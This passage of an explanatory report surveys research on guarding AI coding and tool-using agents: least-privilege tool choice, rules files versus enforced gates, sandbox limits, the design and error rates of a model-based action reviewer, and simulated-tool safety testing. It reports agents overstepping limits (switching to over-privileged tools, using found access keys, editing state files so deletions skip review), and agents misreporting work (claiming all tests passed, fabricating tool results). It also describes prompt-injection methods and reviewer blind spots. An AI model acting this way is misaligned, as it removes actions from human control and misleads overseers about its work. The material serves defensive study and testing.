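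Yang and colleagues counted a violation whenever the agent called a powerful tool within five turns before trying every standard one. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures led to violations even in the better models. Of GPT-5.2's 53 violations, 5 came before it had tried any standard tool, 13 after it had tried one and 35 after it had tried two. The tool errors were unrelated to permissions, and calling the same tool again would have worked.

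Nobody had told these agents to limit their privileges. Their default prompt mentioned that they could try alternative tools after a failure, which arguably invited some of the switching. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models with two additions. One was an instruction to use the tool with the fewest permissions and, after a failure, to retry it or try others at the same level before using a more powerful one. The other was a label on every tool, such as "write, cost 3/10" for a standard tool and "administer, cost 8/10" for a powerful one.

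The labels alone reduced the violation rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved it for that model. Labels in the same format that gave a tool's typical response time had no such effect, so the information about privilege mattered, not just the extra text. On most models, however, the privilege labels mainly delayed the powerful call until the agent had tried all the standard tools once. Combining the labels with the instruction worked better. On seven of the eight models, it raised the share of scenarios that the agent completed without any powerful tool. The largest increase was from 18.8% to 51.1%, which means that the agent still used a powerful tool or failed to finish in nearly half of those runs.

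Programmers often put such instructions in a rules file, a page of text in the project folder that coding agents read. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word rules file with an enforced gate, a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a mock web service. Three coding agents faced four temptations. In one, a request was refused, but there was an old route marked "do not use". In another, a login key had expired, but a more powerful one still worked. The other two were an instruction planted in the agent's reading material and a recommendation to install an invented software package. Dhuri had switched off the agents' own permission prompts.

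With the gate in place, the agents tried to cross a boundary in only 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every one. When Dhuri removed the gate and gave the agents a neutral file of the same length, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a scripting error, he never tested the rules file without the gate on the three boundaries that involved web requests, so the study does not show how well the file works alone. One result hints that the file mattered. OpenCode used an access key it had found in the project in all five runs without the file. In five runs with the file, no such key reached the service, although the gate had to stop one attempt.

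The file also had a drawback that Dhuri did not intend. One of its rules asked for protection against duplicate requests, and another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked, which did not include that protection. Three of four agents followed the task. Codex followed the rule about duplicate requests, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but it failed more than half of the hidden ones. Written rules can conflict without their author noticing, and agents resolve such conflicts differently.

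Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, studied the reverse arrangement, in which the operating system enforces limits that agents aren't told about and discover only when a command fails. They ran 12 coding agents three times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Under the strictest policy, the agents had no administrator rights, could write only to a few folders and could reach only a fixed list of 205 internet domains.

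This policy lowered every agent's success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised the cost of running it by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate and the largest rise in cost. The policy made seven of the tasks impossible, so part of the drop was unavoidable. On the other 82 tasks, success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points. Davidovich and colleagues did not measure how much harm the policy would prevent.

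Agents almost never gave up early when blocked. They did so in 2.7% of restricted runs, compared with 2.4% of unrestricted runs. They either kept going until time ran out or delivered a wrong solution. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 refused connections. In 200 restricted runs of two tasks, the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code when the agent could not download it. These workarounds were harmless because the sandbox left only harmless routes open. In the scenarios of Yang and colleagues, the same persistence led agents to a database tool they did not need. A deployer who enforces a limit would do well to include it in the agent's written instructions, so that the agent does not waste effort on closed routes, and to check that no open route is more dangerous than the closed one.

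### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented model-based reviewer and is very widely used. Anthropic made it the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, and by November interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Most tool calls never reach the reviewer. Calls that only read or search files run without review, as do calls that match a narrow rule set by the user, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic suspends broader rules in auto mode, because allowing every Python command in effect allows everything. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, on the grounds that version control keeps the earlier versions and lets people inspect the changes. The reviewer checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and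 changes to files outside the project folder.

The reviewer is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the feature launched, and it works in two stages. In the first, it is told to err on the side of blocking and answers with a single token, block or allow. If the answer is allow, the call runs. If it is block, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason through the case, and this second answer is final. Most calls pass the first stage, so only a few need the slow, expensive reasoning.

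For each decision, the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might sway the reviewer, and the tool results because an attacker's text would come in through them. If a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to a website, the reviewer never reads the file, but it can still tell that the user did not ask the agent to send the passwords there.

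The reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test cases of overreach when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and tool results. When Anthropic withheld those and the user's messages, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. A known weakness of the chosen design is that if, for example, the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

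The instructions require the reviewer to judge what a command would do, however the agent has packaged it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer must assess the script's contents. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it, and a question such as "Can we fix this?" does not count as approval. More than twenty rules list actions to block, such as mass deletion, switching off logs, searching for login keys and changing resources that the agent did not create. Users can add rules, define exceptions and list the outside services they trust.

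Because the user's messages are the source of authority, they can also switch the protection off. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege different defences leave open, tested auto mode on a set of chosen tool calls. Auto mode allowed every call that the experimenters requested in the user's message. To get verdicts on the calls themselves, they had to put the request in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Anthropic's August post describes one limit to the user's authority. The reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

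When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction looks like a user message to the second agent, so every task would seem authorised. The reviewer therefore compares the task with the real user's request at the handover, while that request is still available. It also checks the second agent's actions before the results are returned, in case a prompt injection affected that agent during the task.

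When the reviewer blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. The agent therefore usually needs only one retry to recover from a wrong block. This matters in long jobs because, if each call has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 reviewed calls is 55%.

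### Auto mode's error rates

The 0.4% comes from the tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, which used three sets of cases.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous call allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous call allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

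The second stage removes about 95% of the wrong blocks, but it also more than doubles the share of real overreach that gets through. A company that cared only about safety could run the first stage alone and accept one wrong block in every twelve calls. Anthropic judged that users would not tolerate that, and people tend to turn off guardrails they find unbearable.

The 17% miss rate corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The rate is also uncertain because Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a model to notice too.

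In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared version history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

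Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement on running without review, but arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Such people may be rare. In a later Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic's analysis of flagged real sessions also favoured auto mode.

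### Requests that leave the target unclear

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently and got a far worse result. Their 128 prompts ask an agent to cancel old computing jobs, delete old stored files or code branches, or restart faulty services. The prompts differ in how directly they state the command, how many targets the wording could match, and whether the targets belong to a low-risk or high-risk system. A fixed policy based on the ticket number, owner and system determines what the user has authorised. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers the job job-dev-4812-a but not the similarly named job-dev-4819-x.

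The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe ones, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

| Task | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
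| Restart services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 | 22 of 111 |

One reason for the high rate is the exemption for file edits. Each simulated project folder contained a file that listed the live jobs, services or stored objects. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the list instead, which had the same effect. These edits, which the reviewer never received, account for 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses. Version control is a sensible safeguard for source code, but it does little for a file that controls a running system. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares several ways of approving agents' actions, notes that permitted file operations inside the working folder still skipped the reviewer in version 2.1.288 of Claude Code.

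The exemption explains only part of the result. Among the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The branch deletions were all shell commands, so the reviewer assessed every one. It allowed 17 of the 22 unsafe deletions, although Anthropic's post gives deleting branches after a vague request to clean up old ones as an example of what auto mode blocks.

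Ji and colleagues stress that their figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two test sets measure different things. Anthropic collected cases in which a person noticed that an agent had gone too far during ordinary work. Ji and colleagues wrote requests at the boundary of what the user authorised, with permitted and forbidden targets that look almost alike. Their 81% shows that the reviewer is weak on this kind of request, which fits Anthropic's own finding that most of its misses were mistakes about consent. It does not estimate how often auto mode fails in use, because ordinary work does not consist of such requests.

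The reviewer's restricted view may also have contributed. Anthropic removes tool results from what the reviewer sees, which keeps out an attacker's text. But the reviewer may need one of those results, the list of jobs and owners, to recognise that the job an agent is about to delete belongs to a colleague.

Claude Opus, a language model, labelled the 253 actions by comparing them with the fixed policy. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Errors at that rate would not change the overall findings.

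Ji and colleagues also ran the same prompts without permission checks. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks in those runs, compared with 42 in auto mode. In the service restart group, safe completions rose from 14 to 19 of 32 with auto mode, even though it blocked only one unsafe action there. With one run per prompt, the overall difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

### Whether reviewers respect permission

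A refund can be permitted on Monday and forbidden on Tuesday if the shop withdraws the agent's authority in between, even though the tool call is identical. A reviewer that has learned only that refunds are risky, or only that they are routine, will misjudge one of them. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this idea. Each of its 50 scenarios keeps the operation and the policy fixed and changes only the evidence of permission, with two versions in which the operation is permitted and two in which it is forbidden. Three security specialists labelled the 200 cases independently and agreed on 186. The test used 160 of these cases, half permitted and half forbidden.

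Two of the eight reviewers made no mistakes: Qwen3.5-27B, a general model with the authorisation policy in its prompt, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies policies supplied by its user. Qwen3Guard, which screens text for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. A forbidden refund contains no offensive words, so installing a content filter is not enough to guard an agent against such operations. NVIDIA's Nemotron safety model allowed 58. Three others each allowed 6 to 17 forbidden operations and refused 8 to 15 permitted ones.

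Differences in what the reviewers were given can explain the gap between the perfect scores and auto mode's 70% miss rate. Jing and colleagues gave each reviewer the full policy, the request and the evidence of permission, while auto mode's reviewer had to infer the limits of the user's consent from a sentence such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Models seem to apply explicit permissions correctly but do much worse when they have to infer them. This suggests that a deployer may gain more from recording permissions explicitly than from using a better reviewer.

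Jing and colleagues also found that a reviewer can appear safe because it is malfunctioning. In one set-up, they asked Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence along with its decision. No forbidden operations went through, but only 10 of the 80 lawful ones did. In most cases, the software could not read the model's answer, so the system blocked the operation by default. These failures accounted for 58 of the 80 blocks of forbidden operations. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, 71 lawful operations went through and still no forbidden ones. A test that counted only prevented harm would have rated the two set-ups as equal.

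Jing and colleagues tested whether adding a second reviewer catches what the first one misses. They used 1,215 further requests, taken from public examples for two policy engines, and treated the engines' own verdicts as the right answers. A request passed only if every reviewer allowed it.

| Reviewers | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Lawful requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
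| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

A strong second reviewer makes up for a weak first one. Qwen3.5-27B removed 260 of the smaller model's 261 wrong approvals and blocked only 8 more lawful requests. Adding a weak reviewer to a strong one helps much less. Safeguard corrected the only wrong approval Qwen3.5-27B had made, but blocked 171 more lawful requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong approval would have done. When a formal policy already exists, as it does for requests like these, the policy engine gives the right answer every time, so no model needs to review them.

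### From single decisions to whole tasks

These benchmarks mostly score a reviewer one decision at a time. *OSGuard*, the benchmark for desktop agents, also measures the outcome of the whole task. In its first part, the best reviewer judged 79.9% of 324 proposed actions correctly.

The second part contains 45 tasks with harmless instructions and a trap in the environment. The designers added extra files, decoy content or protected settings so that the easiest way to finish each task would damage something, but a safe way also existed. They used only tasks whose original versions the agent could complete. The agent finished all 45, 28 of them safely and 17 while breaking at least one safety condition. When the designers added the best reviewer, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 and safe ones stayed at 28.

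The reviewer, which judged 80% of single actions correctly, thus prevented 2 of 17 harmful outcomes. One explanation is that it was much less accurate on actions from the tasks with traps. Many of the other unsafe actions in the first part came from a model asked to propose something unsafe, and those are presumably easier to recognise than a shortcut that advances the task. The reviewer also has to catch the harm at the right moment, and after a block the agent can still reach the same result by a route that looks more innocent. With 45 tasks the effect is uncertain, but these results give no reason to assume that a reviewer that judges single actions well will also prevent harm over complete tasks.

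### Attacks on agents with and without a reviewer

Auto mode has two defences against prompt injection, the reviewer and a separate probe. The probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test the two together in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

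| Agent | Attack success without review | Attack success with review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each. The test is good evidence that these models resisted these attacks, but it provides almost no evidence about what auto mode adds.

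The Codex figures are more informative about review, because the unprotected model failed often enough for a reviewer's effect to be visible. Successful attacks fell from 137 of 720 in Full Access mode to 42 (5.83%) in Auto-review mode, a reduction of about 70%. Part of that reduction may be due to other restrictions that Full Access lifts. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date. The test also left out the protections built into each company's own browser extension.

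The attackers developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the agents in the test. Defences tested only on fixed attacks can look stronger than they are.

In a two-week pilot with two rounds of attacks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that auto mode had missed. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. This partly reverses the original decision to show the reviewer only user messages and tool calls, though the new information describes the state of the repository and is not text that an attacker could write freely.

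Apollo retested the improved reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across these attacks and the ones Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Including the latter makes the reviewer look somewhat better than it is. Anthropic also gives no new false-positive rate, so it is unclear whether the stricter reviewer blocks more harmless work.

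## Testing agents against simulated tools

To measure how often an agent pays the wrong person, testers have to let it make payments. They replace its real tools with simulated ones and leave the agent unchanged, because with real tools each wrong payment would cost somebody money, and nobody could take back a leaked customer list.

Asking an agent what it would do takes less work than testing it with simulated tools, but its answers can mislead. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared language models with and without executable tools, under the same prompts and policies. Access to tools changed how safely the models behaved, and a model could give acceptable answers while taking harmful actions. The paper also counts attempted violations separately from completed ones, because a guardrail that blocks harm can hide how often the agent tries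 to cause it.

### Two kinds of simulated tool

One way to test an agent without running real tools is to have a language model simulate them. To add a tool, the tester only has to write a paragraph giving its name, its arguments and what it returns. When the agent calls a tool, the test software intercepts the call and sends it to the model with the tool's description and the record of earlier calls and replies. The model generates a plausible reply, which the software passes to the agent and adds to the record. At the end, another language model usually reads the record and judges whether the agent did anything harmful.

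In the other construction, which AgentDojo uses, a program holds a real state, such as a table of orders, a mailbox or a set of files. The tester sets the starting state and writes each tool as a function that reads or changes it. For the shop, the refund tool could look like this:

```
order 1182:  paid = 40, refunded = 0

issue_refund(order, amount):
    if refunded + amount > paid, return "amount too high"
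    refunded = refunded + amount
    return "refund issued"
```

A €20 refund call changes the table, and every later lookup reflects the change. If `refunded` is 40 at the end and only one €20 mug was broken, the scoring code records an overpayment, regardless of what the agent writes in its final message.

Gurram (2026) used such functions in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, with three tools each for weather, calendars, medical records and retail. He reran all 10,396 successful calls whose results depended only on their arguments and got the same results, except for run dates in weather forecasts. This repeatability allowed a controlled experiment in which Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first call, such as the city in a weather query, and compared the outcome with that of an unchanged run of the same model on the same task. Over 1,085 pairs, the share of wrong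 outcomes rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it.

### ToolEmu and the realism of invented failures

Safety testing of agents with tools simulated by a language model goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues built in 2023. An automatic evaluator, also a language model, checked the results for unsafe actions. ToolEmu covered 36 toolkits with 144 test cases, most of which gave the agent an instruction that left out something important.

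An emulator can invent a situation that would never arise, so Ruan and colleagues had people check the failures. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, and that people confirmed 68.8% of the failures found as realistic. The failure rate is out of date because it describes models from 2023, but the confirmation rate is still useful because it suggests that nearly a third of the failures in such a test may be false alarms.

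Multiplying the two figures, which yields 16%, does not give a reliable corrected failure rate. The share of false alarms may differ from agent to agent, and checking the flagged failures doesn't reveal those the evaluator missed.

### A real failure and a false one

Suppose the shop tests its agent on the €40 order with one broken mug, and a language model simulates both the order database and the payment service. Two runs end with the same overpayment.

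| Run | Agent's call | Simulated reply | Total refunded with real tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refund €20 | Request timed out | €20 |
| A | Refund €20 | Refund issued | €40 |
| B | Refund €20 | Refund issued | €20 |
| B | Look up the order | No refunds so far | €20 |
| B | Refund €20 | Refund issued | €20, because the agent would have had no reason to make this call |

Run A is realistic because a payment service can move the money and then fail to confirm it in time. The agent should have looked up the order before paying again. The shop can fix this by telling the agent to check first or, better, by enforcing its policy against second refunds.

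Run B is a false finding. The agent did look up the order, but the simulator's reply contradicted its earlier one. A real database would have shown the €20. Retraining the shop's agent on this case might teach it to distrust correct records.

The program above could not produce run B, because the refund and the lookup use the same table. It could not produce run A either, because nobody wrote a timeout into it. A program contains only the situations its author thought of, but a language model can come up with others. A shop could use a model-played tool to search for failures, then recreate each interesting one in a program to check whether it still happens when the tool's replies are consistent.

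An inconsistent simulator can also hide a failure. After the second refund in run A, the simulator might have returned a message that the mug was already refunded, but the shop's real payment service may not have that safeguard. A tester can avoid this problem by judging the action rather than its simulated result. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *SafeAgent*, where a command to delete every file on a computer counts as unsafe even if the simulated computer blocks it for lack of permission.

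### How accurately models simulate state

*EnvSimBench*, by Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), measures how often language models make errors like the one in run B. It contains 400 tool calls from 167 program-based environments. For each call, a model receives the tool's code and the state before the call, and must predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. Liu and colleagues compare this prediction with what the program did. They tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extended reasoning.

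| Fields that the call changes | Test cases | Reply exactly right | State exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66–84% | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

The ranges run from the worst model to the best. All seven models did nearly perfectly on calls that change nothing. On the 300 calls that change something, they got the whole state right in only 10% to 23% of cases. Scores rise again slightly in the last row because of repetitive changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, which a model can produce from one pattern. The very low reply scores come largely from two models that left out the formatting around an otherwise correct message.

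For safety tests, the most worrying errors are those where the reply is correct but the predicted state is wrong, because the agent would see no sign of the error until a later reply contradicted the first. When a call changed at least three fields and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time.

The scoring counts the whole state as wrong if any field is wrong, and some fields hold times from the computer's clock, which no model can predict. In one example, a call that checks a one-time password changes five fields, and all seven models got the timestamp wrong. That error would hardly matter to the shop, unlike a missing refund. In one way, though, the benchmark is easier than ordinary simulation, because it gives models the current state and the tool's code. A simulator like the one in SafeAgent gets neither and has to work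 out the state from the conversation so far. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for the task, which reached 45.3% state accuracy over the full benchmark, against 42.3% for the best of the seven. It too was almost always wrong on calls that changed five fields.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put less weight on fidelity in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model*. They train agents using one small model that generates the tasks and simulates the tools, the user and the judge. In their example, a simulated weather service need not report the actual weather in Seattle, as long as the agent learns to pick the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the answer correctly. Their agents did better than those from rival training methods in most comparisons, so the approach works for teaching tool use.

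Models simulate tool calls well when the calls change nothing, as with a weather query. Tang and colleagues ask that simulated replies be consistent, which is much harder for a refund. Whether an agent pays a refund twice depends on whether the second simulated reply takes account of the first payment.

### Errors in program-based tests

A program that tracks its state correctly can still give a false result, because the tester also has to write the tasks, the scoring and the software that runs the agent. Gurram's audit of his own benchmark found mistakes in all of these. In 360 of the 945 tasks he could verify, the stored solution contradicted the request the agent received, for example by naming a different product.

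The scoring method mattered even more. Gurram had originally compared each agent's final answer with a reference text, but many of those texts only described the task, such as "Event deleted". An agent that claimed to have deleted an event would match that text whether or not the event was gone. When Gurram instead checked the tool calls, the resulting state and the values in the answer, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the same 306 runs fell from 63.4% to 5.6%.

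Some agents also reported results from tools they had never run, in up to 42.5% of runs depending on the model. The test software caused much of this apparent dishonesty. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, the software accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. The model had still made up a result, but other software might have run the tool first and let the model use the real result. Companies should therefore test an agent in the same software that will run it in production.

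### Generating risky situations automatically

ToolEmu has only 144 test cases for 36 toolkits. SafeAgent generates cases automatically and then trains agents on the failures it finds. GPT-4o receives a group of tools and a kind of harm, such as financial loss or data loss, and writes a user instruction that could cause that harm. The instruction can be ordinary, vague or malicious. The agent then works on the task with simulated tools, while an evaluator judges each proposed action. When the evaluator finds an unsafe action, SafeAgent saves the instruction and everything that happened up to that point as a risky situation. Each situation costs about $0.10 and takes about a minute to produce.

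The tool simulator has an ordinary and an adversarial version. In one example, a user asks the agent to post a text file on Twitter to share his joy. The ordinary simulator fills the file with a harmless line about joy. The adversarial simulator, which also receives a description of the possible harm, fills it with the user's income and insults about a colleague. Only the adversarial version tests whether the agent notices that it should not publish the file, but it also makes such dangerous situations far more common than they are in real life.

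Zhou and colleagues turn risky situations into training data by letting the agent retry. A second model criticises each unsafe attempt, and the agent tries again until the evaluator accepts an action or ten rounds have passed. They then train the agent to choose the accepted action in that situation. They tested four open models on two sets of 50 simulated situations. The share of situations in which the agent acted safely on its first attempt rose by about 45 percentage points on average. On the set drawn from ToolEmu's tasks, it rose from 20–36% to 58–78%. The agents also completed more of their tasks, according to a manual check, so they had not become safer by refusing to act.

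GPT-4o both approved the safe actions used for training and graded the tests, so part of the gain could come from training agents to match its judgments. Its safety verdicts agreed moderately with human annotators' verdicts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement among the annotators was only somewhat higher, at 0.63.

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) automates the construction of program-based environments and uses them to study prompt injection. A language model reads sample tasks, works out what data, rules and operations the environment needs, and writes the environment as a Python program. One agent tries out the tools while another checks the results against the rules, and the method drops environments with too many errors. Further steps fill the environment with data and write long tasks for it.

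The system also creates the attacks automatically. It searches each environment for text fields that one tool can write and another can read, such as the comment on an order. It runs the task once without an attack to see which of these fields the agent reads, then adds malicious instructions to one of them. A language model writes small test functions in advance for every task and attack. These functions check the final state, so no model has to judge the outcome. The benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 environments with 512 tools, and a task takes 15.6 steps on average, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo.

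Attacks worked better when the agent met them early in the task, when they appeared near the end of a tool's reply, and when they were in free text rather than a structured format such as JSON. Tool designers may therefore be able to reduce the risk by returning structured data. Training on ToolHazard's environments also improved results on AgentDojo, which other researchers had built by hand. For Qwen3-8B, attack success fell from 29.2% to 18.3%, and task success rose from 43.1% to 52.1%.

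### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

One realistic failure in a simulation is enough to show that the agent can fail that way, and the shop needs no statistics to act on run A. How often the failure will happen is a separate question. The rate in use is

failure rate = Σ (share of real cases in situation *s*) × (chance that the agent fails in *s*),

summed over all situations *s*. A simulated test can estimate the second factor for the situations it contains. The first factor depends on the shop's customers and payment service, and testers replace it with their own choice of cases.

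Suppose the agent pays twice in 30 of 100 simulated timeouts. If the real payment service times out on one refund in 1,000, the shop can expect about 3 double payments per 10,000 refunds. If it times out on one in 20, the shop can expect about 150. The test doesn't measure how often the real service times out, and the shop can find that rate only in the payment service's records. The estimate also assumes that the agent treats a simulated timeout like a real one, which may not be true if it recognises the test.

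ToolHazard shows how much the choice of cases can matter even within one benchmark. Mou and colleagues wrapped the malicious instructions in six different wordings. The results for three of them, on the same tasks, were:

| Attack wording | Attack success, GPT-5 | Attack success, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Basic combined | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Tool selection | 59.1% | 32.6% |
| Reasoning criteria | 45.0% | 63.2% |

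GPT-5 would seem nearly immune in a test that used only the first wording and defenceless in one that used only the second. The chance that a customer's message will hijack the agent also depends on how many customers attack and what they write, so neither figure measures it. Mou and colleagues kept only the environments where the agent would come across the attacker's text, which makes sense for a stress test but raises the rate further above that of ordinary use. They state that their benchmark does not directly estimate the risk in production. OpenAI's deployment simulation instead draws its cases from real conversations.

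Simulated tests are more reliable when they compare two agents on the same cases, or one agent before and after a change, but the ranking may hold only for those cases. GPT-5 is the safer model in the last row of the table and the more vulnerable one in the row above. Li and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, was only 0.10. It is 1 if all rankings are identical, and four random rankings would average 0.25. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks covered different risks, including harmful requests, prompt injection and the pursuit of a goal at the expense of rules. But a shop cannot assume that the safest model on one benchmark is also the safest against every other risk.

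When a model simulates the tools, two agents that make the same call may get different replies. SafeAgent runs its simulator at a fairly random setting to produce varied situations. This helps find failures, but comparing agents fairly then requires many runs of each case.

### Comparisons with real tools

The direct way to validate a simulation would be to run the same agent on the same tasks with simulated and real tools, and compare how often it causes harm in each case. No published study appears to have done this, and the closest evidence comes from a different comparison.

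*MCP-Persona* (2026) compares replies from program-based copies of 14 tools in Lark, a workplace app, with the real tools' replies in 50 recorded interactions, half of them successful and half failed. The copies were built from records of how the real tools behave. On two measures of similarity to the real text, their replies scored about three times as high as those of a simulator based on the documentation alone, which tended to return generic errors where the real server gave a specific code. Similar replies make it more likely that an agent will behave the same way with the copies as with the real tools, but they don't establish that it would do harm equally often.

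*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents in a sandbox with a real file system, a real database and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Whether an agent admitted a failure or made up a result depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. A simulated tool that gives the same error message for every problem could therefore miss the faults that lead agents to invent results. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) found a large and uneven gap between tests under clean conditions and tests with noisy requests, misleading tool descriptions and unreliable tools. Larger models did not reliably close the gap. Because the testers added these problems deliberately, the results show that agents are sensitive to such conditions, but not how well they would perform in a particular company.

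SafeAgent includes a rough check against real systems, using 32 risky situations involving terminal commands that three annotators collected on real computers. Training on simulated risks raised the share of safe actions in these situations by 29 percentage points on average, about a third less than the 45-point gain in simulation. Before this training, GPT-4o acted safely more often than Llama-70B on the ToolEmu tasks (34.7% against 20.0%) but less often on the 32 real-world cases (21.9% against 37.5%). With so few cases, the reversal could be chance. It also doesn't isolate the effect of simulation, because the situations differed as well as the tools.

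A sandbox with real software avoids part of the problem, since a real database keeps a record of each refund. The shop could also have its agent send refunds of a few cents to the shop's own account through the real payment service. A dozen of these refunds would show what a timeout from that service looks like and whether the order record already lists the refund when the timeout occurs, but they would be too few to measure a failure rate.

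## Previewing an action before it takes effect

Tests with simulated tools run before an agent is deployed, on cases the testers chose. Once deployed, the agent handles files that no tester has seen, and the same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on what those files contain.

*Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a routine request to a coding agent. The user asks it to delete a project's build artifacts, which are files that can be regenerated from the source code, and then rebuild the project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. `make` looks up what "clean" means in the project's Makefile, a list of instructions. In one project, the Makefile deletes only a folder of build artifacts, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's entire history. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command sees the same text in both cases, so whatever it decides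 is wrong for one of the projects.

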